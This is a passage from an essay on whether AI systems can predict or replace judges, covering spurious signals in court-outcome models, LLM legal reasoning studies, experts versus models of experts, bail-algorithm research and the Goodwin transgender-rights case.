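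The word was informative because of how the Court lays out its documents. Of the 7,000 training cases in one dataset, 2,600 were inadmissible and were labelled "no violation". The facts in these decisions nearly always open with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representation. In a full judgment, this information appears in an earlier section, which the dataset leaves out. Paragraph numbers in the facts also indicated the outcome, because they start lower when there is no earlier section. The length of the text and the identity of the accused state correlated with the outcome too. Some of these signals would exist before a ruling, unlike the leakage that worried the critics of the 2016 program. For example, a lawyer knows from the start which state the complaint is against, but the state's identity is not a reason to find a violation.

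Santosh and colleagues deleted the paragraph numbers and dealt with the other signals in two steps. They first trained small decision trees to predict the outcome from words and phrases. They listed those the trees used, removed them from the text, and repeated the process to find more. An expert on the Court then marked which items on the list were legally relevant and which were distractions. This took the expert much less time than annotating thousands of cases would have.

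The next step was adversarial training. One part of the network, the feature extractor, turns the text into a set of numbers, and another part uses these numbers to predict the verdict. The researchers added further parts, called discriminators, which try to recover the distractions from the same numbers, for example which state was the defendant. The discriminators learn to do this as well as they can, while the feature extractor learns to help the verdict prediction and make the discriminators fail. In outline, the feature extractor tries to minimise:

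error on the verdict − λ × error on the distractions

The positive number λ sets the weight of the second term. If training works, the numbers keep the information that is useful for predicting the verdict and lose most of what identifies the state or the type of document.

To test the result, the researchers estimated how much each part of the text had contributed to the model's prediction and compared these estimates with the passages that legal experts had marked as relevant. The retrained models consistently matched the experts better than models trained only to predict outcomes. This improvement required a change in the training objective, because training only for agreement with judges does not stop a model from using signals that predict the outcome, even if they are legally irrelevant.

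But a model can rely on the right passages without reasoning well about them. Two lawyers can underline the same paragraph about a prisoner's cell and draw opposite conclusions from it. The models in this study did not write any reasons, so nobody could check how they got from the relevant passages to a prediction.

### Twenty-two cases on freedom of expression

Newer models do write reasons. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 decide recent cases under Article 10 of the European Convention, which protects freedom of expression. In these cases, the Court decides in turn whether the state interfered with someone's expression, whether the law provided for the interference, whether the interference served a legitimate aim such as public safety, and whether it was proportionate to that aim.

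The researchers tried three prompts. The first gave the model the facts and asked for an assessment and a decision, without guidance on the steps to follow. The second set out a legal expert's description of the steps. The third had the model first work out the steps from the Court's official guide to Article 10. Three senior law students then compared the model's assessments with the Court's and rated how thoroughly the assessments handled each step and how concise they were.

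| Prompt | Thoroughness, out of 5 | Conciseness, out of 5 | Decisions matching the Court, of 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No guidance | 3.95 | 3.87 | 18 |
| Expert's steps | 4.45 | 4.38 | 17 |
| Official guide | 4.22 | 4.10 | 17 |
| Always "violation" | none | none | 17 |

The expert's steps produced the best-rated reasoning, but the model's accuracy with them was 0.77, the same as if it had answered "violation" every time. The prompt without guidance produced the lowest-rated reasoning but the highest accuracy, 0.82.

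The difference between 0.77 and 0.82 is a single case, so it is no evidence that better reasoning makes predictions worse. Twenty-two cases are also too few to show that better reasoning doesn't help, because a gain of ten percentage points would mean only about two more correct decisions. The study does show that accuracy on a sample of this size and kind is almost no guide to the quality of the reasons, because answers without reasons were as accurate as the best-rated opinions.

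The ratings also have limits. They come from three people and one model, on one article of the Convention. Each student saw two of the three assessments of a case side by side, which may have exaggerated the contrast between them. The model worked from facts that the Court had selected for its judgment, and the researchers gave it the list of precedents that the Court had cited, so it did not have to find the relevant law. Because the students measured thoroughness against the Court's assessment, a good argument that the Court had not considered might have scored badly. To that extent, the rating also measures agreement with the Court, but with its reasons rather than its verdict.

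Raina and colleagues conclude that the model's analyses were structurally complete but shallow. This is harsher than their students' average ratings of around four out of five, but it fits better with another of their measurements. The paragraphs of fact that the model cited overlapped only moderately with those the Court cited, with an F1 score of 0.51 to 0.53 across all prompts. The model may therefore have reached many of the Court's verdicts by relying on partly different facts.

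The researchers also had three other language models do the students' job. The models agreed with one another but only weakly with the students. A developer who used them to improve a model's legal reasoning would be training it to meet other models' standards, and lawyers might not find its reasoning any better.

### Why courts owe reasons

A fair procedure normally includes giving reasons, even when the verdict is right. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, quote the legal scholar Peter Cane, who counts among the elements of a fair hearing "the right to a reasoned decision" that addresses the parties' arguments.

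Courts give reasons partly to make appeals possible. A lawyer would challenge the trial court's good-faith ruling against Chatrie by arguing about what the officers should have known, and the appeals panel's finding that there had been no search by arguing about the privacy of location records. If the courts had written only "denied", neither the lawyer nor the higher court would know where to look for a mistake.

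Reasons also guide people in later cases. Anyone else who deals with a federal banking agency needs to know why Patrick Thompson won his case about misleading but true statements, not just that he won. A model trained on results alone probably couldn't infer that reason from one case, because many rules would have led to the same result.

Finally, a court owes the losing party a reasoned decision. The loser may have to pay money or go to prison, and the reasons show that somebody considered their argument and found an answer to it. A correct verdict alone does not show this, so a tenant whose strongest point goes unanswered has grounds for complaint even if the eviction was lawful.

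The duty to give reasons has exceptions. A jury can convict someone of murder without explaining why, and the Supreme Court turns away thousands of petitions a year, usually without giving reasons. Other safeguards justify these practices. Twelve citizens must agree on the conviction after hearing the evidence in public, and a petitioner to the Supreme Court normally already has a reasoned decision from a lower court. Someone who wants a machine to decide cases without giving reasons would need to point to similar safeguards.

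### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Posner doubts that models can meet the duty. In the April lecture, he said that they produce plausible legal arguments but that it is not clear whether the reasons they give actually motivate their decisions. The undisclosed reasoning of some current models adds to the doubt. GPT-5.4 reasoned at length before producing each assessment, but OpenAI supplies only a summary of that reasoning, which was empty in half of the cases without guidance. Raina and colleagues therefore graded only the final text and compared the hidden reasoning to a court's private deliberations.

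The same doubt applies to judges. In the war-crimes experiment, the defendant's character had a large effect on the judges' decisions, but Spamann and Kloehn report that the judges' written reasons dealt with the precedent and policy and did not mention character. This fits the legal realists' view of judging. The judges may still have been honest, since people often do not notice what influences them.

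This kind of experiment is a good way to test the reasons that a judge or a model gives. Changing a fact that the decision-maker calls irrelevant should not change the decision, but reversing a precedent that it calls decisive should. GPT-4o dismissed sympathy as irrelevant, and sympathy did not affect its decisions. On this one point, its reasons matched its behaviour better than the judges' reasons matched theirs. This does not prove that the written argument produced the decision, because both might come from the same hidden process. But it matters to litigants whether stated reasons match decisions, and researchers could repeat the test for any fact that a model claims to ignore.

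Posner also offers an explanation for the models' formalism. Their training text contains what he calls the "official story" of law, the reasoning in published opinions, but not the motives and institutional pressures behind it. If that is right, a model could learn to follow that reasoning more faithfully than the judges who wrote it. Posner treats this as a limitation, but it might help a litigant who would otherwise lose because of an unpleasant personality.

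How much sincerity matters depends on what the reasons are for. A higher court can check whether the stated reasons support the result without knowing what the judge was thinking. Sincerity matters more when reasons are meant to guide people, because those who plan around a stated rule will find their plans fail if something else decides their cases. It matters most when reasons are meant to answer the losing party, because reasons that had nothing to do with the decision don't really answer that party.

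Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that no AI judge can give the right kind of reasons. Even a system that accurately predicted how a good judge would decide would rely on correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, and so reach the right outcome in the wrong way. This is a very good description of the networks that Santosh and colleagues studied. It is less convincing for GPT-5 in the car-accident case. The model's answer changed when the court moved from Wyoming to South Dakota or the accident moved from Kansas to Nebraska, but not when only the parties' likeability changed. Correlations in text may well underlie that behaviour, but they would have to track the legal rule closely. It is then not obvious what is missing, unless a reason counts only if someone understands it. Experiments on outcomes cannot settle that claim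 about minds.

### Persuasive text as evidence

Until recently, a well-argued opinion was fairly good evidence that someone had worked through the case, because it was hard to write one otherwise. Adam Unikowsky, an appellate lawyer, gave Claude entire case files and asked it for judicial opinions. He took their persuasiveness as a sign that models were ready to help judges. In *Generative Misinterpretation*, Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein (2026) draw the opposite lesson. They argue that if a machine can produce persuasive legal prose without legal reasoning, such prose no longer shows that anyone has done that reasoning.

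They are right about the inference, though their point is narrower than the phrase "Potemkin interpretation" suggests. Fluent text is weak evidence of sound reasoning, but the reasoning in a given text may still be sound, and a reader can look up the precedents and check each step. Checking is harder in law than in mathematics because an opinion can go wrong by leaving something out. If Claude omits the one case that goes against its conclusion, every sentence in the opinion may still be true. The losing side's lawyers would normally point out the omission, but only if they get a chance to respond.

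Grimmelmann and colleagues set two further tests for using a model to interpret legal texts. The method has to be reliable, so that trivial changes to the question do not change the answer. It also has to measure the right thing. They compare a model's output to a survey of breakfast cereal eaters about the sun's surface temperature, which could be conducted flawlessly and still not measure that temperature. When Judge Kevin Newsom asked a model in 2024 whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, its answer was useful only if it reflected how ordinary people use the word.

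Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Not ready for the bench*, tested both requirements and got poor results. Changing the format of a question could lead a model to a very different interpretation, and the models' answers correlated only weakly to moderately with human judgments. GPT-5's perfect record on the car accident came from a different kind of task. Wyoming has a definite rule about which state's law applies, which a model can learn from legal texts, while no such rule exists about trampolines. A model's consistency on settled doctrine is therefore a poor guide to its consistency on the meaning of a disputed word, where a judge is more likely to want help.

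### How far advocates can sway a model

Rewording a question should not change a ruling, but a good legal argument sometimes should. A hearing is pointless if nothing the parties say can change the ruling. A judge who always agrees with the more skilful lawyer is no better, because the ruling then depends on who could afford that lawyer. Suttle and Lillis studied where language models fall between these two extremes.

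The researchers chose 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland, because they assumed that a dissent marks a question to which any answer would be controversial. Language models of varying ability, acting as advocates, wrote arguments for each side. Other models, acting as judges, ruled on each case after reading a summary of it and a selection of these arguments. Because the facts and the law in each case stayed the same while the advocates changed, any difference in the rulings had to come from the advocacy or from chance.

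Suppose a model rules for the tenant in 80 of 100 trials when the tenant has the stronger advocate, and in 40 of 100 when the landlord does. Changing the advocates shifts the result by 40 percentage points. If a second model's figures are 62 and 58, the advocates hardly matter. That might be because the second model applies the law carefully or because it favours tenants whatever anyone argues, so a small difference does not by itself show good judging.

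Most earlier research on persuading language models used a single persuader. Suttle and Lillis tested models with both a single persuader and two opposed advocates, and found that having two changes how persuadable a model appears. Results from one-sided tests are therefore a poor guide to how a model would behave in court, where both sides argue.

It also matters what persuades the model. An advocate may win by citing a better precedent or by writing more elegantly, but only the precedent should count. Suttle and Lillis try to separate legal content from rhetorical form, and compare the models' responses with human experts' ratings of the same arguments. Even the experts cannot say who should have won these appeals, because the judges themselves were divided. The effect of argument order is easier to assess, since it can be tested without knowing the right answer. If a model rules for the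 tenant when the tenant's argument comes first and for the landlord when the landlord's does, at least one ruling is wrong.

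## Whether a model of judges can judge better than they do

Judges get tired, misread files and take a dislike to people. A model trained on their rulings might learn how they usually decide without learning these lapses, and so decide better than any of them. If so, predicting judges' decisions would be one way to improve on their judgment, and the difference between predicting and judging would matter much less.

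### How often a 90 percent match is right

Suppose that every case has one right answer and that a court gets 85 of every 100 cases right. A model that predicted this court perfectly would also get 85 right, because it would repeat the court's 15 mistakes. A judge who never made a mistake would agree with the court in only 85 cases, and so would score lower on agreement than a system that matched the court in 90.

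How often that system is right depends on which ten cases it decides differently from the court. Each case has only two possible outcomes, so when the system and the court disagree, one of them must be right. The system is right in 95 cases if the court was wrong in all ten, but in only 75 if the court was right in all ten.

In general, let c be the share of cases the court gets right, d the share in which the system disagrees with it, and x the share in which the system disagrees and the court is wrong. The system gains x and loses the rest of its disagreements:

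system's accuracy = c + x − (d − x) = c − d + 2x

Since x lies between zero and d, the system's accuracy lies between c − d and c + d. It can reach the upper limit only if it disagrees with the court no more often than the court errs. A system that disagreed with this court in 20 cases could correct at most 15 mistakes and would have to add at least five of its own, so it would decide at most 95 cases correctly.

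The system can beat the court only if the court is wrong in more than half of the cases where they disagree. Random disagreement would not achieve this. If the court is right in 85 of 100 cases, ten random disagreements would correct 1.5 mistakes on average and add 8.5, leaving the system right in 78.

### Clinicians and their models

Psychologists studying how experts make diagnoses found one way a model can judge better than the person it models. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, pointed out that a clinician "has his days". Boredom, fatigue and distraction lead the same person to judge the same patient differently on different occasions. This variation is random error, which can only make the clinician less accurate. Goldberg asked whether a model of the clinician could remove this error without information about which judgments had been correct.

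The data came from 29 clinical psychologists and 861 psychiatric patients. Each patient had taken a personality questionnaire that produced 11 scores, and each psychologist rated every set of scores from least to most psychotic. The patients' diagnoses, either psychosis or neurosis, served as the right answers. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced their ratings. He then compared how strongly the psychologist's ratings and the weighted sum each correlated with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

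The models did better than the psychologists they copied in 86 percent of comparisons, but the improvement was small. The average correlation was 0.31 for the models and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built each model on a tenth of the patients and tested it on the others, 72 percent of the models still did better, so the improvement did not depend on testing the models on the same patients used to build them.

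An equation shows where the improvement comes from:

expert's correlation = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

model's correlation = G × Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well the best possible weighted sum predicts the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well the expert's own weighted sum predicts the expert's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums' predictions. C measures any skill that a weighted sum cannot express, such as noticing that two scores have a special meaning in combination.

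On average, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's correlation is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or 0.31. The typical psychologist's first term is smaller, at 0.24, because the psychologist does not follow the weighted sum consistently. The second term adds about 0.05 for skill that the model lacks, which offsets most of the 0.07 gained by replacing the psychologist with a consistent model.

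Averaging many experts' opinions also reduces random error. If 29 people make independent errors of the same typical size, the error in their average is less than a fifth as large. The average rating of all 29 psychologists correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, which was better than the typical psychologist or the typical model. A model of that average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed much of the random error, so modelling could remove little more, and it still lost some of the subtlety in the psychologists' judgments.

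### Knowing which way the evidence points

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes tested whether a model of an expert keeps the expert's wisdom and drops the lapses. He compared such models with weighted sums whose weights he and a colleague had picked at random. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that higher test scores, for example, always counted in a student's favour.

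| What people had to predict | People | Models of those people | Random weights | Equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses, set by a formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

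The models beat the people in all five studies, but random weights did about as well as the models, and equal weights did better. The people's own weights clearly helped only in the ellipse study. Most of the benefit seems to have come from adding up the right facts every time, with each counted in the right direction. The exact weights matter little, because different weighted sums of the same facts usually rank people in much the same order.

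This makes the models' success less flattering to the experts, but experts are still needed because somebody has to know what to look for. In one study that Dawes describes, doctors examined tissue samples from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each sample and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a statistical model that used the recorded features did.

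Dawes knew of one published exception to the finding that models of judges predict better than the judges themselves. Forty-three bank loan officers examined financial ratios for 60 firms and predicted which would go bankrupt. On average, the officers predicted correctly for 74 percent of the firms, and models of the officers did so for 72 percent. Goldberg later rescaled the ratios, because some had very uneven distributions, and found that 72 percent of the new models beat the officers they copied. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone did best, classifying 80 percent of the firms correctly.

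A weighted sum suits these tasks unusually well because the facts are numbers that everyone agrees on, and an increase in any one of them usually shifts the answer in a consistent direction. Lawsuits are seldom like that. One fact can reverse the significance of another, as when a signed contract turns out to be forged, and the parties may dispute both the signing and the forgery. Today's models can handle such combinations better than a weighted sum can, but the advantage Goldberg found came from consistency, and a more flexible model may also reproduce more of the experts' mistakes.

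### A mistake that every judge makes

Suppose 100 tenants sue for the return of their deposits. In 80 of the cases, the judges understand the law, but each judge makes a random mistake one time in ten. The other 20 tenants paid in cash and should win, but every judge wrongly believes that such tenants need a written receipt. These tenants therefore lose unless a random mistake produces the right result.

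A typical judge gets 72 of the ordinary cases and two of the cash cases right, or 74 in all. A model that has learned how judges usually rule gets all 80 ordinary cases right and no cash cases. It agrees with the typical judge in 90 cases and gets six more right. A panel of three judges who vote independently would get about 78 right, so voting would achieve most of the same improvement.

For the tenants who paid in cash, the model is slightly worse than the judges. Two of these tenants used to win by accident, and now none do. Training on more judges or more years of rulings would not help, because the belief about receipts is a systematic error that all the judges share. Averaging over any number of judges would not remove it, just as averaging many people's moral verdicts does not remove a prejudice common to the whole population. Goldberg quotes the psychologists Cronbach and Gleser,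 who warned in 1965 that a simulation of judges who weigh information improperly will also weigh it improperly.

The example shows that a model can be more accurate than every judge and still be wrong every time about one group of people. To find out whether real judges' errors are mostly random or mostly systematic, researchers need a kind of decision where they can learn, at least sometimes, who was right.

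### Bail in New York

Bail decisions come close to allowing a test of whether a model can judge better than judges do. Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. Under New York law, judges were supposed to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, and court records show whether a released defendant did return.

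In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They set some cases aside for a final check and divided the rest into training and test sets. Their main model was a large collection of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. It used a defendant's age, current charge and criminal record, but not race, to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date.

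Judges released 48.5 percent of the defendants whom the model placed in the riskiest 1 percent. Of those released, 56 percent failed to appear, compared with 15 percent of all released defendants. Stricter judges jailed many additional low-risk defendants, rather than only more of the riskiest. This is hard to explain if the judges knew how risky the defendants were, released the riskiest because they thought jail too harsh, and differed only in their tolerance for risk.

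The researchers then trained a second model on the judges' decisions, without any information about who later missed court, to predict how likely a judge was to jail a defendant. This is a model of the judge in Goldberg's sense, so the study could compare three ways of choosing whom to jail: the judges' own decisions, a model of those decisions, and a model of what defendants did afterwards.

Comparing a model with judges is difficult because the outcomes are missing for everyone in jail. If a judge jails a man who would have come back to court, the mistake does not appear in the records. Researchers can estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants who were released, but those estimates can be wrong. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a judge who notices gang tattoos and never releases young men who have them. If the data do not mention tattoos, these young men look the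 same as those who were released, and a model may wrongly treat them as equally safe.

The researchers reduced this problem by using differences between judges. Within the same courthouse and period, judges received cases almost at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The most lenient fifth of judges released 83 percent of defendants. The researchers started with these released defendants, whose outcomes are all known, and used each model to choose more people to jail until the total jailed matched that of a stricter group of judges. This method only moves people from release into jail, so it never requires a guess about how someone in jail would have behaved if released.

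| Who chooses the additional people to jail | Fall in missed court dates when jailing rises 6.6 points | Rise in jailing needed for a 9.9 percent fall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The second most lenient fifth of judges | 9.9% | 6.6 points |
| Model of the judge | 13.4% | 4.7 points |
| Model of defendants' conduct | 20.1% | 2.8 points |

The model of the judge did better than the judges, as Goldberg would have expected, even though it lacked the information they had about how a defendant looked or behaved in the courtroom. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that whatever else influenced the judges was mostly noise. Because the model drew on many judges, part of its advantage could have come from pooling their opinions. The researchers therefore trained models on individual judges who had heard at least 5,000 cases, and these models also outperformed the actual judges.

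The model of conduct did much better still. Both models used the same kind of information about defendants, so the gap between them roughly measures the judges' consistent errors about how those facts relate to missing court. Removing random error achieved about a third of the possible improvement by one measure in the table and half by the other. The rest required information about what defendants had done, which no model of the judges' decisions could supply.

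The study's best-known estimates are less secure because they depend on guesses about how people in jail would have behaved if released. If the model had made every release decision, it could have reduced missed court dates by about 25 percent without jailing more people, or reduced the number in jail by about 42 percent without more missed dates. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried the most pessimistic assumption, that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court, and the reductions were still about 14 and 19 percent. It therefore seems that the model would have done better than the judges, though how much better is uncertain.

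A later analysis of the same city supports a more limited claim. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions?*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan found that no set of preferences and private information about the defendants could make sense of the decisions of at least 32 percent of judges. The figure is a minimum, so the other judges may have made mistakes too. It suggests that the evidence of outright mistakes is strong for a sizeable minority of judges and weaker for the rest.

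### When a judge knows something the model does not

Many American courts now give bail judges an algorithm's recommendation and let them override it. Researchers can use the overrides to test whether judges have useful knowledge that the algorithm lacks. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain one.

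A judge who overrides the algorithm may agree that a defendant is risky but think the risk worth taking. In a randomised trial of another bail tool, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) found that the tool tended to be harsher when it disagreed with judges. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they compared those defendants with the 80 percent the algorithm rated safest. The better predictor was the one with less misconduct, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, among the people released.

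The outcomes for jailed defendants were missing here too. The researchers estimated them by comparing judges, who again received cases more or less at random. If misconduct changes steadily as judges release more people, researchers can extend that trend to a judge who releases everyone. This works well when some judges already release nearly everyone, as several did in this city.

By this method, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69 percent did worse than releasing the same number of people at random. The second figure is quite uncertain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The researchers also estimate that if the judges released all defendants, 14.7 percent would commit misconduct, compared with 15.9 percent of those they did release. This comparison of rates reflects badly on the judges, but releasing everyone would still raise the total from about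 13 cases of misconduct per 100 defendants to about 15, because more people would be free to commit it.

The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm, and they are the most important evidence against replacing judges with models of their decisions. Angelova and colleagues trained a model to predict release decisions from the information available to the algorithm. As in New York, the less skilled judges did worse than this model, but the more skilled judges did better. The more skilled judges had useful knowledge that the model left out, so copying them without it made the decisions worse.

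Much of that knowledge was in the file. Judges in this city usually decided before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, so a defendant's manner in court probably explains little. In a survey, the skilled judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and the defendant's finances, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less skilled judges also relied too heavily on out-of-state addresses, which are weak predictors of risk, and became harsher after hearing the case of another defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

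A model given more of the case file might catch up with the better judges. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of this research, notes that the additional information made skilled judges' decisions easier to predict and less skilled judges' decisions harder to predict, which fits the idea that the skilled judges used it consistently. The review calls the evidence suggestive because there were only 62 judges. Angelova and colleagues also warn that their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably, so a court could not easily choose the best judge to copy.

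Judges' overrides can also be fairer or less fair than the tool's recommendation. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) describes a risk tool in Kentucky that widened racial gaps in release because judges rejected its lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. In Virginia, a tool would have lengthened young people's sentences if judges had always followed it, but they prevented some of that harm by overriding it. A model trained on judges' decisions could learn either pattern, the unequal treatment in Kentucky or the leniency towards the young in Virginia, depending on which decisions it was trained on.

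### What the model is allowed to know

Whether a judge's error counts as random can depend on the model's inputs. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct barely changed. A model that does not know the date would average the election effect over the whole year, so the effect would nearly disappear. A model that knows the date could learn to jail more people before elections, which would make it more accurate at predicting the judges but worse at deciding cases.

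A developer who wants a model to improve on judges should sometimes withhold information from it, even if that information would help it match their decisions. This is hard because other facts can stand in for the missing one. A model that isn't given a defendant's race may still have the defendant's address, which can indicate race. The developer must also first decide which influences are legitimate, and the judges' record does not contain that decision.

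Algorithmic recommendations can influence the decisions used to train later models. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright found that a lenient recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. A model trained on those decisions would partly copy the old algorithm, including any of its mistakes that judges had accepted.

Human inconsistency can occasionally help a model escape a shared bias, but only if the record includes results. Suppose an employer's managers are prejudiced against applicants without degrees but hire a few of them on a whim. If those people do well, a model trained on job performance can learn that the prejudice was wrong. A model trained only on whom the managers hired would treat them as exceptions to the usual pattern. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* finds that enough noise, or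 random inconsistency, in biased human decisions can allow better learning methods to overcome the bias. It also finds that reducing the bias is more likely than removing it completely, which takes extreme conditions.

### Courts with no later outcome

Missed court dates are a useful check on bail judges because they don't depend on any judge's opinion of the case. But they can't be observed for people held in jail, and they don't settle how many innocent people a court should jail to prevent one missed hearing. Data Collaborative for Justice's *Release Assessment Report* (2025) also describes a tension in New York's statute, which requires judges to do what is needed to secure a defendant's return but to consider listed factors, some of which may be unrelated to returning. A judge who gives weight to those factors may follow the statute more closely but predict less accurately.

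Kleinberg and colleagues chose bail because its legal aim is narrow, and they warn against extending their argument to sentencing. A sentencing judge may consider not only reoffending, which researchers can measure, but also deterrence, retribution and remorse. A model that predicted reoffending better than the judge would not necessarily choose better sentences.

Most appellate rulings can't be checked, even partly, against what happens later. Nothing Patrick Thompson did after his case, for example, could show whether a ban on false statements covers misleading ones. Researchers can instead test decisions against a settled rule, as in the car-accident experiment. But GPT-5's high score there doesn't show that imitating judges works, because a model trained on those judges' votes would probably have learned their mistakes.

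A model that copies judges is most likely to improve on them when they already rely on the right facts and their mistakes vary from one judge or day to the next. The model also needs nearly all the relevant information they use, but must not receive the facts that trigger their mistakes. Routine decisions made quickly by one person are the best candidates. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) cites research from 2001 in which simple decision trees accurately reproduced British bail decisions using only a few facts. The paper also gives reasons to let people override the model, such as errors in the data and unusual or morally relevant facts that the model never receives.

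A model of the United States Supreme Court is unlikely to judge better than the justices do. Nine justices vote on each case, which removes some individual lapses, much as averaging their judgments did for Goldberg's psychologists. Many of the remaining disagreements recur along the same ideological lines, so a model will learn them as part of how the Court decides. If one side is wrong about how to read statutes, the model will predict that side's answer whenever that side has the votes.

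In other courts, researchers could compare a system with the judges directly, without knowing how often the judges are right overall. Only the cases where the two disagree affect the comparison, so reviewers could re-examine those carefully without knowing which answer came from the judge. If a system disagreed with a court in 100 of 1,000 cases and the reviewers sided with the system in 60, it would have made 40 mistakes in those cases and the court 60, an advantage of two percentage points across all 1,000.

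But the reviewers would have to be free of the errors that the judges share. If they also believed that tenants who pay cash need receipts, they would side with the model in all ten of its disagreements with the typical judge, including the two that the model got wrong, and would put its advantage at ten points instead of six. They would never look at the other 18 cash cases, because the model and the judge gave the same wrong answer in them.

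## Cases in which the court changes course

A model trained on past rulings will repeat the patterns in them, but judges can depart from those patterns. In July 2002, the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Christine Goodwin, a transgender woman, on questions it had decided against other applicants in 1986, 1990 and 1998.

### Four cases about a birth certificate

Mark Rees's birth certificate recorded him as female. According to the Council of Europe's summary of the case, he had lived as a man since 1971, the National Health Service had paid for his treatment, and his passport gave his title as "Mr". But English law still treated him as a woman for purposes such as marriage and pensions, and the authorities refused to change the certificate. In *Rees v. United Kingdom* (1986), the European Court of Human Rights found no violation of Article 8, which protects private life,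 or of Article 12, which protects the right to marry.

Article 8 can require a state to take action as well as to leave people alone. How much action it requires depends partly on the margin of appreciation, the latitude the Court leaves to each state. This margin is wide where European countries differ, and the Court found little common ground on the recognition of transgender people. It also accepted that the British birth register was a record of historical facts. But it said the law was in a transitional stage and that the United Kingdom should keep the matter under review.

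Caroline Cossey, a fashion model, wanted to marry a man, but English law did not allow it. She argued that her case differed from Rees's because Rees had no partner who wanted to marry him. The European Court of Human Rights (1990) thought this made no difference and said it would need "cogent reasons" to depart from its earlier judgment. It found none, and in *Sheffield and Horsham v. the United Kingdom* (1998) it again declined to depart from its case law. That judgment and the other three record the votes.

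| Case | Judges finding a violation of private life | Judges finding a violation of the right to marry |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Rees* (1986) | 3 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| *Cossey* (1990) | 8 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| *Sheffield and Horsham* (1998) | 9 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| *Goodwin* (2002) | 17 of 17 | 17 of 17 |

Goodwin had to wait until 65 for the state pension that other women received at 60, and she could not marry her male partner. The judgment, printed in the European Court of Human Rights' *Reports of Judgments and Decisions* (2002), relies largely on considerations that the Court had already discussed in the earlier cases. It now weighed them differently:

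- In 1998, the Court had counted the doubts about the causes of transsexualism, the judgments' term, against the applicants. The doubts remained in 2002, but the Court thought it more significant that doctors widely recognised the condition and treated it.
- European states still had no common approach to the practical consequences. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, even reported no statistical increase in the number of European states giving full recognition. The Court gave more weight to a continuing international trend, which included Australia and New Zealand.
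- In 1986, the Court had distinguished a change of gender from an adoption, which the register did record. In 2002, it treated adoption as proof that the register could survive another exception, for an estimated 2,000 to 5,000 people.
- The Court had said in *Rees* that the health service's help with treatment did not affect the result. It now found it illogical for a state to pay for surgery and then refuse to recognise the outcome in law.

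Some things had changed. In April 2000, a government working group had set out options for reform, including full recognition, but the government had not acted on them. The Court also found no concrete harm to the public that would outweigh Goodwin's interests. On marriage, it no longer accepted that biology alone must decide who counts as a man or a woman. It described as artificial the argument that Goodwin still had the right to marry because she could marry a woman.

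### What a forecaster could have seen

A model trained on rulings up to 1998 would very probably have predicted that Goodwin would lose, because her case concerned the same country, the same articles and nearly the same facts as three earlier cases that applicants had lost. The closest case that an applicant had won was *Case of B. v. France* (1992), but that applicant had faced worse difficulties in daily life, as the European Court of Human Rights acknowledged in *Goodwin*. Always predicting "no violation" would have been wrong only about *Goodwin* among the four British cases, an agreement score of 75 percent.

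A model that tracked the votes might have done better. The share of judges finding a violation of the right to private life rose from 20 percent in 1986 to 44 percent in 1990 and 45 percent in 1998. A straight line fitted to those figures reaches about 56 percent in 2002, a narrow win for Goodwin. But three points are very little evidence, and nearly all of the rise came before 1990. At the pace from 1990 to 1998, the applicants would have needed about 70 more years to win a majority.

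The same method fails on the right to marry. The vote had moved against the applicants between 1990 and 1998, and a straight line puts their support in 2002 at about 16 percent, or fewer than three of the seventeen judges, but all seventeen voted for them.

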